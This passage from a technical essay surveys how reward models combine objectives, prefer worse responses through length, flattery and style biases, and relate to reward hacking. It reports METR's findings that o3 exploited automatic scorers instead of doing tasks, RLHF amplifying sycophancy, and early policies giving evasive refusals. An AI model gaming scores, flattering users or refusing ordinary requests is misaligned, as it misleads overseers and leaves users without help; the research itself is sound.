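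They blame the style outputs. On normal pairs, complexity and verbosity should be about equal, but the predicted differences varied widely from pair to pair, and this noise could outweigh a real difference in quality. Their measurements also suggest a more basic problem, which is that the model could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The average predicted difference in correctness was 0.00 on normal pairs and −0.32, in favour of the worse answer, on easy pairs. Joint training raised both figures to 0.43 and made the complexity predictions much steadier.

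### Learning the weights

A model with separate outputs needs weights to combine them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety matters more for a dangerous request than for a maths problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, has 19 outputs trained on ratings from eight datasets. A second network, the gate, uses the prompt to assign each output a weight. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1.

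The team found that most of the outputs rose with verbosity, so any such weights would reward long answers. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score v from each output:

adjusted sᵢ = sᵢ − λᵢv.

They chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted output had no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its embedding. That embedding stayed frozen during training, so the improvement came from using information already in it. But the gate also learned from additional preference data, so the separate outputs may not explain the whole improvement.

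The gate also reintroduces pooling, because it learns its weights with the Bradley–Terry loss from comparisons that don't record the objective. If every comparison resembled the tone and accuracy example, the gate would have to give tone more than five times the weight of accuracy to reproduce A's 60% win rate, and B would lose despite its higher average quality.

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid learning the weights. They had a language model rate responses from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of the ratings, a measure of how evenly the ratings spread over the possible scores. Ratings with higher entropy predicted less accurately which response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

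ENCORE gives rule k a weight proportional to e^(−Hₖ/2), where Hₖ is the rule's entropy. On the safety part of RewardBench it scored 88.5, compared with 86.0 for a gate like ArmoRM's, 85.5 for equal weights, and 82.7 for a single-output model trained from the same starting model. With a different starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1 and a single-output model scored 79.3, but equal weights scored only 77.7, so separate outputs can do worse than a single one when the rules are poorly weighted.

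Li and colleagues suggest that high-entropy ratings resemble random guessing. That may be true of these ten rules, but entropy doesn't measure reliability in general. A rule that gave every response the same score would have zero entropy and receive the largest weight, although it couldn't separate any two responses. Ratings can also vary widely because the responses themselves differ. The paper's theorem doesn't show that high-entropy rules are unreliable, because it assumes that the high-entropy rule fails to rate better responses higher.

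### Yes-or-no principles

A fixed list of objectives can miss what mattered to the annotator. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took the objectives from people's comments instead. They started with 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and written feedback on both. A language model extracted principles from the feedback, such as "accuracy of information", and marked whether the response satisfied each one, yes or no. The model had to cite the passage that supported each answer.

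The team kept a principle only if every annotator of that response had mentioned something similar. This cut about 1.2 million extracted principles to 100,000, or 33,000 after merging the annotators' versions. Most volunteers agreed with the extracted principle and answer in 88.9% of the 126 samples checked.

The reward model receives a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". The reward is

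log P(yes) − log P(no).

The team compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data.

| Test | Bradley–Terry | Yes-or-no principles |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 89.2 | 85.5 |
| RM-Bench, normal pairs | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 78.5 | 83.6 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 68.9 | 76.3 |

The Bradley–Terry model did better when the detailed answer was right and much worse when the concise answer was right, as one would expect if it relied more on detail as a sign of quality.

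The principles model scored well partly because the researchers supplied a suitable principle for each category of test question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question, its overall scores fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench. Both scores were still higher than the Bradley–Terry model's, but most of the advantage on JudgeBench was gone. The method also doesn't specify how to weigh one principle against another. When the researchers trained a policy, they scored each response on the principle attached to that training example, so principles that annotators mentioned often had more influence.

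### Can a dominated response still win?

With accurate scores and positive weights, a dominated response cannot get the higher reward. The proof takes two lines:

1. If A is better than B on every objective, then sᵢ(A) − sᵢ(B) > 0 for every i.
2. If every wᵢ > 0, then R(A) − R(B) = Σ wᵢ(sᵢ(A) − sᵢ(B)) > 0.

The scores only have to rank A and B correctly on each objective. The weights can change from prompt to prompt, as ArmoRM's do, because both responses answer the same prompt and so get the same weights.

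One negative weight breaks the argument. Suppose the reward is 0.5 × helpfulness + 0.5 × correctness − 0.4 × verbosity.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 2.2 |

B gets the higher reward although A is more helpful and more correct. If brevity is also an objective, B is better on that objective, so it isn't dominated. But if the only objectives are helpfulness and correctness, or if users also want detail, B is dominated. The annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer* (2023), HelpSteer2's predecessor, define complexity as a scale from simple to complex, and low verbosity as direct, without extra words. Neither scale measures how much detail a particular user needs.

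ArmoRM's gate can't assign negative weights, but its correction for verbosity can still give verbosity a negative weight overall. The correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores and cancels out the verbosity score itself, so the overall weight is negative when those multiples are positive. This may be justified if annotators overrated long answers, because the subtraction then makes the scores more accurate, but it does harm when the longer answer is better.

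Results on RM-Bench hint at this drawback. Zhang and colleagues compared NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model and ArmoRM with seven single-output models. NVIDIA's model scored lowest of the nine on easy pairs, where the detailed answer is right, and highest on hard pairs, where the concise answer is right. A penalty on length would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the models.

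### Shared errors and hidden trade-offs

Accurate scores are harder to ensure than positive weights. Annotators often misjudge several objectives at once. For example, someone who misses a factual mistake in a fluent answer may overrate both its correctness and its helpfulness. If the ratings put two responses in the wrong order on every objective, no choice of positive weights can correct the order.

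Averaging doesn't remove such errors either. If five ratings have independent errors of equal size, their average has one fifth of the error variance of a single rating. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average still has 92% of that variance. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so the two provide little independent evidence. This figure isn't the correlation between their errors, since good answers tend to be both helpful and correct.

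Some objectives are also much noisier than others. *Poolwise* (2026) estimates that one annotator's HelpSteer2 ratings, measured against the other annotators', have a reliability of 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for coherence. Wang and colleagues found that coherence correlated less strongly with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in the original HelpSteer data (0.50, down from 0.63), probably because most of the newer responses were coherent. Their formula still gives coherence a weight of 0.45.

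Even when the scores are perfectly accurate, the weights in a weighted sum set a trade-off that is easy to miss. In that formula, a gain of about 1.2 points in helpfulness offsets a loss of one point in correctness. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, instead combines scores in a weighted geometric mean, which penalises a low score on any objective more heavily than a sum does. With this method, the less truthful response in the earlier UltraFeedback example still scores higher, by 3.76 to 3.72.

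Dai and colleagues make the trade-off more explicit by setting a limit on average cost. During policy training, the weight on harmlessness rises when the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. They compared this adjustable weight with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low fixed weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, improved both objectives, but by less than the adjustable weight did.

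*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) goes further by letting annotators call two options incomparable. Its version of the Bradley–Terry model gives that answer a higher probability when one option is much better on some objectives and much worse on others. Developers would still need a rule for choosing between such options, but the data would record where the objectives conflict.

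## How often trained reward models prefer the worse response

Researchers have found many errors in trained reward models, but the error rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Besides the loss, pooling and confounding, two more ordinary possible causes are careless mistakes by annotators and too few training comparisons of the relevant kind. Both tend to pull accuracy towards 50%, which is what guessing between two responses would achieve. Accuracy well below 50% needs another explanation, because the reward model must have learned something that favours the wrong response.

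### One objective or two

Bai and colleagues encountered the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022. Some of their early policies gave evasive answers, such as telling users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed displeasure. They attributed this to too much training on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A policy can score well on red-teaming prompts by declining to answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful.

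Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured how learning both objectives hurts a reward model's performance. They trained reward models on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, the harmless half, or both. They did this with six small language models (three versions of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2) and three random seeds, for 54 reward models in total, all trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The joint models had access to every comparison that the single-objective models had, so a smaller dataset can't explain any drop in their performance.

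The table shows accuracy for the SmolLM2 models on new comparisons of the kind each one had trained on.

| Parameters | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

With joint training, the smallest model lost about six points and the largest lost only one. This suggests that the small models lacked the capacity to learn both standards, and that a single score can mostly reflect both when the prompt shows which one applies. The pattern isn't entirely consistent, since the largest GPT-2 model also lost about six points.

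Results on public benchmarks were less reassuring. These figures are averages over all six language models.

| Test | Correct choice | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | Refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe requests that sound unsafe | Answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | Better answer | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
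| LLMBar, similar instructions | Answer to the right instruction | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

On dangerous requests, the joint models preferred the compliant response 58% of the time, compared with 4% for the models trained only on harmlessness. Across eight harmlessness tasks, the joint models averaged 61% and the harmlessness models 71%. Across 17 helpfulness tasks, the joint models averaged 50%, one point below the helpfulness models.

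Across the safe and unsafe XSTest requests combined, the joint models were right 72% of the time, the helpfulness models 61% and the harmlessness models 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two objectives interfere with each other, but the single-objective models are a misleading standard because those trained on harmlessness preferred refusals almost regardless of the request.

Their measure of "behavioural retention" has a similar problem. Of the cases that at least one single-objective model got right, the joint model also got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. But when two single-objective models disagree about a pair, one of them has to be right, so perfect retention would require the joint model to match the correct one every time.

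The failure on dangerous requests could come from confounding by type of prompt. The largest SmolLM2 joint model did almost as well as the single-objective models on familiar comparisons, yet it preferred the compliant response for 31% of dangerous requests. If it had learned to recognise HH-RLHF's red-teaming conversations and apply the harmlessness standard only to them, it would score responses to an unfamiliar kind of dangerous request by helpfulness. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary how closely the type of prompt was associated with the objective.

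The LLMBar result must have a different cause. In these pairs, the worse response answers a similar but different instruction, and both the joint models and the helpfulness models preferred it more than three quarters of the time, so mixing in harmlessness data can't be the reason. Workers may have rewarded fluent answers without checking that they addressed the question, or fluent answers in the training data may usually have addressed it. The harmlessness models' 74% doesn't show that they are better at identifying good responses, since they chose the worse answer in 82% of the easy AlpacaEval pairs. They may just give low scores to the responses that the helpfulness models score highly.

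### Inside the joint models

To find out how the objectives interfere, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons in each single-objective model that were most active on that model's own type of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness selections overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random selections from the same layers.

These shared neurons mattered most to the joint models. Switching them off lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off neurons important for only one objective never lowered accuracy by much more than one point.

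The researchers then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-objective model into the joint model. They scored each result as 1 if the two copies changed the joint model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, so the two objectives seem to use these neurons in conflicting ways. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, which is little evidence of conflict.

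Competition for neurons would explain why the loss on familiar comparisons was smaller for larger SmolLM2 models. It also resembles the first explanation, in which a reward model that can't fit every comparison has to compromise. But the compromise here is between objectives that favour different responses. The experiment doesn't show a joint model preferring a response that is worse on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

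Even when a joint model ranked a pair correctly, its rewards were closer to zero than those of the single-objective models, which is also a sign of pooling. Contradictory labels on similar pairs would have this effect, because the reward gap that best fits the labels shrinks as they become more evenly split.

### Disagreement with human labels

Another way to look for errors is to compare a reward model's rankings with the labels in its own training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this for 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, using two 435-million-parameter reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The second model was trained on the first one's data plus HH-RLHF. The first model agreed with the human choices in 57% of pairs, and the second in 74%. So even after training on these data, the second model gave the rejected response the higher score in 26% of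 pairs.

The team also asked GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether each response was helpful and harmless. In the table, "right" means only that the reward model preferred the response that the human chose. The last column covers pairs whose two responses GPT-4 Turbo judged differently.

| Before HH-RLHF | After HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
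| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

When the reward model disagreed with the human label both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo usually agreed with the reward model. It also rated the two responses as no different in 73% of all pairs. Both results suggest that many of the disagreements come from noisy labels or near-ties. Since the workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, a reward model that ranked every pair as the researchers did would disagree with roughly 37% of the workers' labels. The 26% therefore can't be used to estimate how often reward models prefer worse responses.

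GPT-4 Turbo could make some of the same mistakes as the reward model, such as overrating polished writing. However, training on HH-RLHF seems to have reduced this tendency in the reward model. Revel and colleagues estimated how much each feature added to the reward with the others held fixed. After training, the effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, while that of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09.

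The reward models showed some sensitivity to style. When a small language model rewrote 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, agreement with the human choices fell by three points, to 71%. Of the features tracked, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by about 12% if the chosen response became less positive or the rejected one more positive. This could reflect confounding between tone and quality, but the effect is small.

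Disagreement is about as common on UltraFeedback. *Helpful or Safe?* compared two general-purpose reward models, Skywork-V2-8B and ArmoRM, with the dataset's overall verdicts on 500 random pairs. The models agreed with the verdicts on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, respectively, but ArmoRM's separate safety output agreed on only 45.2%. The paper interprets this as evidence that the verdicts reflect one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, which fits the pooling explanation. However, 45.2% is only slightly below chance, and many ordinary requests raise no safety question, so much of the disagreement may be noise.

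### Surface features in strong reward models

Tests that change one feature at a time give clearer evidence because they don't rely on noisy labels. Fein and colleagues ran several such tests on five reward models: three from Skywork's V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, like those in *SEAL*.

A test of length bias paired each wrong answer to a school maths problem with a correct one of similar length (184 and 171 words on average), then with a correct one stretched to 477 words. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the first kind of pair but usually chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models made the opposite error, preferring the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and may have overcorrected.

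To test for flattery, the team kept only questions a reward model answered correctly by itself. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and measured how often the reward model favoured that answer.

| Reward model | Favoured a wrong suggestion | Favoured a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
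| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Even the best model stopped ranking the correct answer first almost a quarter of the time when the user suggested a different one. A lack of knowledge can't be the main reason, since the model had ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion.

Two other tests involved features with no obvious connection to quality. Moving the correct answer to a different place in a list changed the results by 2% to 28%. Rewards also correlated with how closely a response resembled the typical output of a particular language model. These correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models, accounting for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the rewards ranked responses.

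Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases by finding the direction in the embedding that best tracked each feature and deleting it. This reduced the length and hedging biases, and in some models the position bias, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. The reward models could evidently judge quality without those directions. But the method couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without doing other damage, such as reducing agreement with right ones. Confounding would produce this result if users in the training data were usually right, because agreement would then be evidence of correctness. The same result would also occur if annotators simply liked agreement, and the tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

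A reward model can prefer a surface feature without violating Pareto optimality. If brevity is one of the objectives, a short wrong answer is better on that objective than a long correct one. Similarly, an answer without a hedge is more direct. To show that the preferred response is dominated, researchers have to compare the two responses on every objective.

### Biases that nobody thought to test

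*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to search for biases instead of starting from a list. One model looks at sampled responses with their rewards and proposes features that might raise the reward. Other models make minimal edits that add or remove each feature. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. The search keeps the most promising candidates, proposes variations on them and repeats.

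The team applied the search to Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. It produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics they tried, and 10 passed a final statistical test on new prompts. On prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on politics, the reward model often favoured responses with three spaces between words. In one batch, triple spacing raised the reward by 0.41 on average, although the judge preferred it only 3% of the time. The search found this pattern by chance, after one sampled response contained a typing error. Unlike extra spaces, spelling mistakes and repeated words lowered the reward.

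The reward model also gave higher rewards to responses with invented facts, by an average of 2.52 when specific false details were added to answers about plausible events that had never happened. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size implies that the invented version would win about 93% of comparisons, but the judge preferred it in 16%.

These two biases probably have different causes. The bias towards triple spacing most likely comes from too little data, because the training comparisons can't contain many triple-spaced responses. Another reward model could fit the same comparisons equally well and give responses with extra spaces lower scores. Invented details are more like the false election answer in Bai and colleagues' test. Annotators who didn't check facts may have rewarded such details, or specific details may usually have accompanied good answers about real events.

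When preference comparisons provide little guidance, the language model a reward model is built on may determine the ranking. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared ten reward models and found that those built on Llama favoured language about "agency", while those built on Gemma favoured "communion". These differences come at least partly from outside the preference data.

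The search looks for failures, so it can't show how common they are. Its results also depend on the judge, and an edit that adds one feature may change others. The team used editing models from three companies to reduce that risk.

### What the embeddings contain

Confounding is more likely when a reward model can't detect what annotators cared about, as in the hedging example. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built MRMBench, a benchmark that tests for such gaps. They freeze a reward model and train a simple classifier to predict a response's label from the model's embedding of it. The labels cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and come from PKU-SafeRLHF and the original HelpSteer.

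In the easier version, each objective has two labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect". The reward model with the best average, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, scored 90.9% on harmlessness but only 72.6% on correctness and 71.1% on helpfulness. A baseline reward model of the same size, also built on Llama 3.1 and trained on open-source preference data, scored 80.4%, 69.4% and 66.3%. The better model therefore led by 10.5 points on harmlessness but only 3.2 on correctness.

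Some of the other scores are less informative than they appear. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and two scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness. This would happen if the classifier had given every response the most common label, in which case a reward model could score 90.9% on complexity even if its embedding contained no useful information about complexity.

The low scores for correctness make the hedging example more plausible, since a reward model that represents correctness poorly may rely on features that accompany it. The scores don't prove that the information is missing, because a more complex classifier might find it and errors in the human ratings limit how high any score can go. MRMBench tests embeddings rather than rankings, so it doesn't measure how often a reward model prefers the worse response.

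### Has anyone counted dominated responses?

No published study appears to have measured how often trained reward models give a higher reward to a response that is worse on every separately rated objective. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen but report no experiments. The 25% rate of harmful preferences in Siththaranjan and colleagues' mixed-data experiment doesn't measure this either, because a harmful response to a jailbreak may also be the more helpful one.

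In Nasipuri and colleagues' test with human voters, a linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of unanimous verdicts, which is the nearest measurement of how often trained reward models prefer the worse response. In their synthetic data, with 11 voters and 50 responses, the Bradley–Terry reward fell further behind their own method as the voters disagreed more. This fits the idea that disagreement limits the weights, so that minimising the loss means getting small comparisons wrong. But the embeddings were frozen, so the rate in ordinary reward models could be much lower.

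Datasets with a rating for each objective could supply the missing count. UltraFeedback alone contains roughly 384,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt. An experiment could work as follows:

1. Set aside some prompts for testing. For each remaining pair, pick one of the four objectives at random and label the response with the higher rating on it as preferred.
2. Train an ordinary reward model on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.
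3. Find the pairs in which one response has the higher rating on all four objectives, and count how often the other response gets the higher reward.

In these labels, a dominated response never beats the response that dominates it. If the reward model still reverses such pairs in its own training data, the likely causes are the loss, the model's limits or incomplete training. If it reverses only pairs from the test prompts, too little data or confounding is more likely. A larger dataset should remove errors caused by scarce data but not those caused by missing information. With 1,000 dominated pairs and a true reversal rate of 2%, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points.

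Mistakes in the ratings could easily obscure an effect of that size. Suppose one in ten of the apparently dominated responses is actually as good as its rival. A perfect reward model would then seem to reverse about 5% of the pairs, more than twice the rate that Nasipuri and colleagues found. Researchers could reduce this problem by requiring a gap of at least two points on every objective, or by using HelpSteer2 and keeping only pairs on which all annotators agree. In HelpSteer2 they would also have to leave out complexity and verbosity, because a higher score on either doesn't consistently mean a better or worse response.

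The count also depends on how researchers treat ties, which are common on a five-point scale. *GPDPO* (2026), a paper on training policies with separate rewards for correctness and length, found 6,374 pairs in one training run where one response was better on both rewards. When it also counted pairs that tied on one reward, the number rose to 52,421. The triple-spaced responses are harder to read but otherwise unchanged, so they count as dominated only if ties are allowed.

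## How these errors differ from reward hacking

Once developers train a policy against a reward model, the policy may adopt the model's ranking errors as habits, and a capable policy may find flaws in the score by itself. Take the reward model from the hedging example, which adds 0.62 to the score of any hedged answer. Its flaw can show up in three ways:

- **Fitted error.** The reward model scores a hedged wrong answer above a direct correct one.
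- **Drift.** Developers train a policy against the score. Hedged answers earn more, so training makes them more common. The policy doesn't need to represent hedging as a flaw in the score, or to represent the score at all.
- **Deliberate exploitation.** A capable policy recognises that the user wants a correct answer and that the score favours hedges, and it hedges to get the reward.

Drift and deliberate exploitation can produce identical responses. They differ in what the policy represents when it generates a response, which is much harder to observe than the response itself.

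### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional failure occurs because the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high score also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose a reward is the sum of quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 3 points above average then has an expected quality only 1.5 points above average, but it is still a better choice than one that scores 2 points above average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the harm is mild when errors are normal but can be severe when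 very large errors are more common. If the errors have heavier tails than quality does, quality can fall as scores rise among the top-scoring responses.

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches responses for which the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The linear reward in the six-response example could fail this way, because its error was tiny between near-copies but large for a response further away.

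Causal failure occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length as its example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, selecting for a high reward model score can give longer answers that are no better. Confounding in preference data leads to this kind of failure once a policy trains on the score.

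Adversarial failure requires an agent that games the measure. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the language models in its experiments as too weak to do this.

Deliberate exploitation is adversarial, and drift can involve any of the other three types. An error in a fitted reward model isn't yet a Goodhart failure, because nobody has optimised against the model, but later optimisation can act on the error. Pooling fits the four types least well. In the tone and accuracy example, the pooled reward correlates imperfectly with average quality, which resembles the regressional type. But the error is systematic, so discounting high scores for random error would leave the two responses in the wrong order.

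### A documented case of deliberate exploitation

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 model programming tasks that a program scored automatically. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 sometimes exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work. In one task, o3 was asked to write fast code but returned an answer that the scoring program had already computed. When METR then asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

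METR contrasts o3 with an older system that learned to play a boat-racing game. The older system had no general knowledge of what the designers wanted, so it couldn't have known that it was exploiting a flaw. It isn't always clear that o3 knew either, because on some tasks it reliably judged its exploits to be in line with the user's intentions.

Reward hacking remains a problem. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR tried to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

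These tests don't measure how often policies deliberately exploit reward models fitted to preferences. Programs calculated the scores, and METR points out that o3 received no reward for them. Its behaviour is evidence of what it had learned in training, where similar exploits had presumably been rewarded.

### What counts as reward hacking

Researchers disagree about which of these errors count as reward hacking. Deng and Yang (2024) use the term "data-induced reward hacking" for cases where data and training reinforce features that merely accompany the preferred response. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists the amplification of superficial traits as the most common form of reward hacking. In this broad sense, reward hacking includes a policy's drift towards hedging.

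The formal definition that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 doesn't include intent either, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it. Under this definition, two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Almost any fitted error meets this condition. If one policy always wrote the better response and another always wrote the worse one, the true and fitted rewards would rank the two policies in opposite orders. This makes the fitted reward hackable, but it doesn't imply that any policy has hacked it.

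*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for cases where a policy improves its score by exploiting omissions or artefacts, and warns against combining different mechanisms into one rate. This narrower definition is more practical because, under the wider one, a report of reward hacking could mean that annotators liked long answers or that a model tampered with a test, which have different causes and remedies.

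### How a fitted error becomes drift

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a policy adopt an error in its reward. Their example is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They assume that training reaches the best trade-off between reward and staying close to the starting model. In that case

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

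where β measures optimisation pressure. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing response has a reward of 1, and every correcting response has a reward of 0. With β = 1 the policy agrees 54% of the time, and with β = 2 it agrees 76% of the time. Nothing in this calculation requires the policy to recognise that agreement is a flaw.

The exact condition for amplification is that e^(β × reward) has a higher average among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. When β is small, this reduces to a condition on the mean reward gap:

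mean reward gap = average reward of agreeing responses − average reward of correcting responses.

Each average weights responses by how often the starting model writes them. If the gap is positive, weak optimisation increases agreement. The increase is small if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because training then has few such responses to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the preference labels, using comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's judgements exactly, the mean reward gap equals the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing response. If it doesn't, as can happen when judgements are pooled, the two values can even have opposite signs. In one case they constructed, the log-odds average +0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07.

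Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing responses can win almost every mixed comparison and still have the lower average reward, which makes the gap negative. For example, suppose every correcting response has a reward of 0. Four fifths of the agreeing responses have a reward of 2.2, so each beats a correcting response 90% of the time. The other fifth give dangerous advice, have a reward of −9 and almost never win. Agreeing responses then win 72% of mixed comparisons, but their average reward is −0.04.

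Higher win rates require much more extreme rewards. With two groups like these and an overall win rate of 90%, the dangerous responses would have to win fewer than one comparison in a billion billion. The lemma is therefore most relevant when the win rate is moderate.

The mean gap can also mislead. In the same example, if the starting model agrees half the time, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 88% even though the gap is negative. Training almost eliminates the dangerous responses but makes the mildly sycophantic ones more common. Agreement falls, as the negative gap would suggest, only when β is below about 0.004.

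Shapira and colleagues measured how often the gap is positive in three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The mean gap was positive for roughly 30–40% of questions.

They then had a different language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement rose on questions with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. This supports the predicted direction, which was based on gaps measured on other models' responses. However, the team had used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting responses, so part of the gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

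Some errors slow training without leading to reward hacking. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a policy can stall near a bad response whose reward is above the policy's current average but below that of the best response.

### Noisy labels and best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection means choosing the highest-scoring of n responses. It applies optimisation pressure without training a policy, so the language model can't learn anything about the score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues used it to study the effect of noisy labels in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). They treated the scores of an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as the true reward and used them to label pairs of responses. They trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 of these pairs, with either clean labels or 25% label noise. Each small model then scored 12,600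 responses to each of 800 prompts.

In some runs, the true reward of the selected response rose with n and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. This pattern was stronger with noisy labels and with less training data, but it also happened with clean labels. In other runs, the true reward fell from the start.

Random label noise doesn't produce a statistical artefact by itself. Reversing a random quarter of the labels changes a response's share of wins from p to 0.25 + 0.5p, which leaves the ranking by Borda count unchanged. The noise probably caused the decline by making a limited dataset less informative. Khalaf and colleagues call the decline reward hacking, but the language model only wrote responses for the reward model to choose from.

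They also state a theorem that the true reward can change direction at most once as n grows, but this isn't true in general. Let u be a response's percentile by score, from 0 to 1, and suppose its true reward is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. The average true reward of the selected response rises to 0.55 at n = 4, has fallen to 0.45 by n = 30, and reaches 0.92 at n = 1,000. Finding one peak therefore doesn't show that increasing n further can only lower the true reward.

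### When exploitation begins

In ordinary training, researchers rarely know which biases a score contains or when a policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to the reward. One language model graded each response against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction-following) and HealthBench (health questions).

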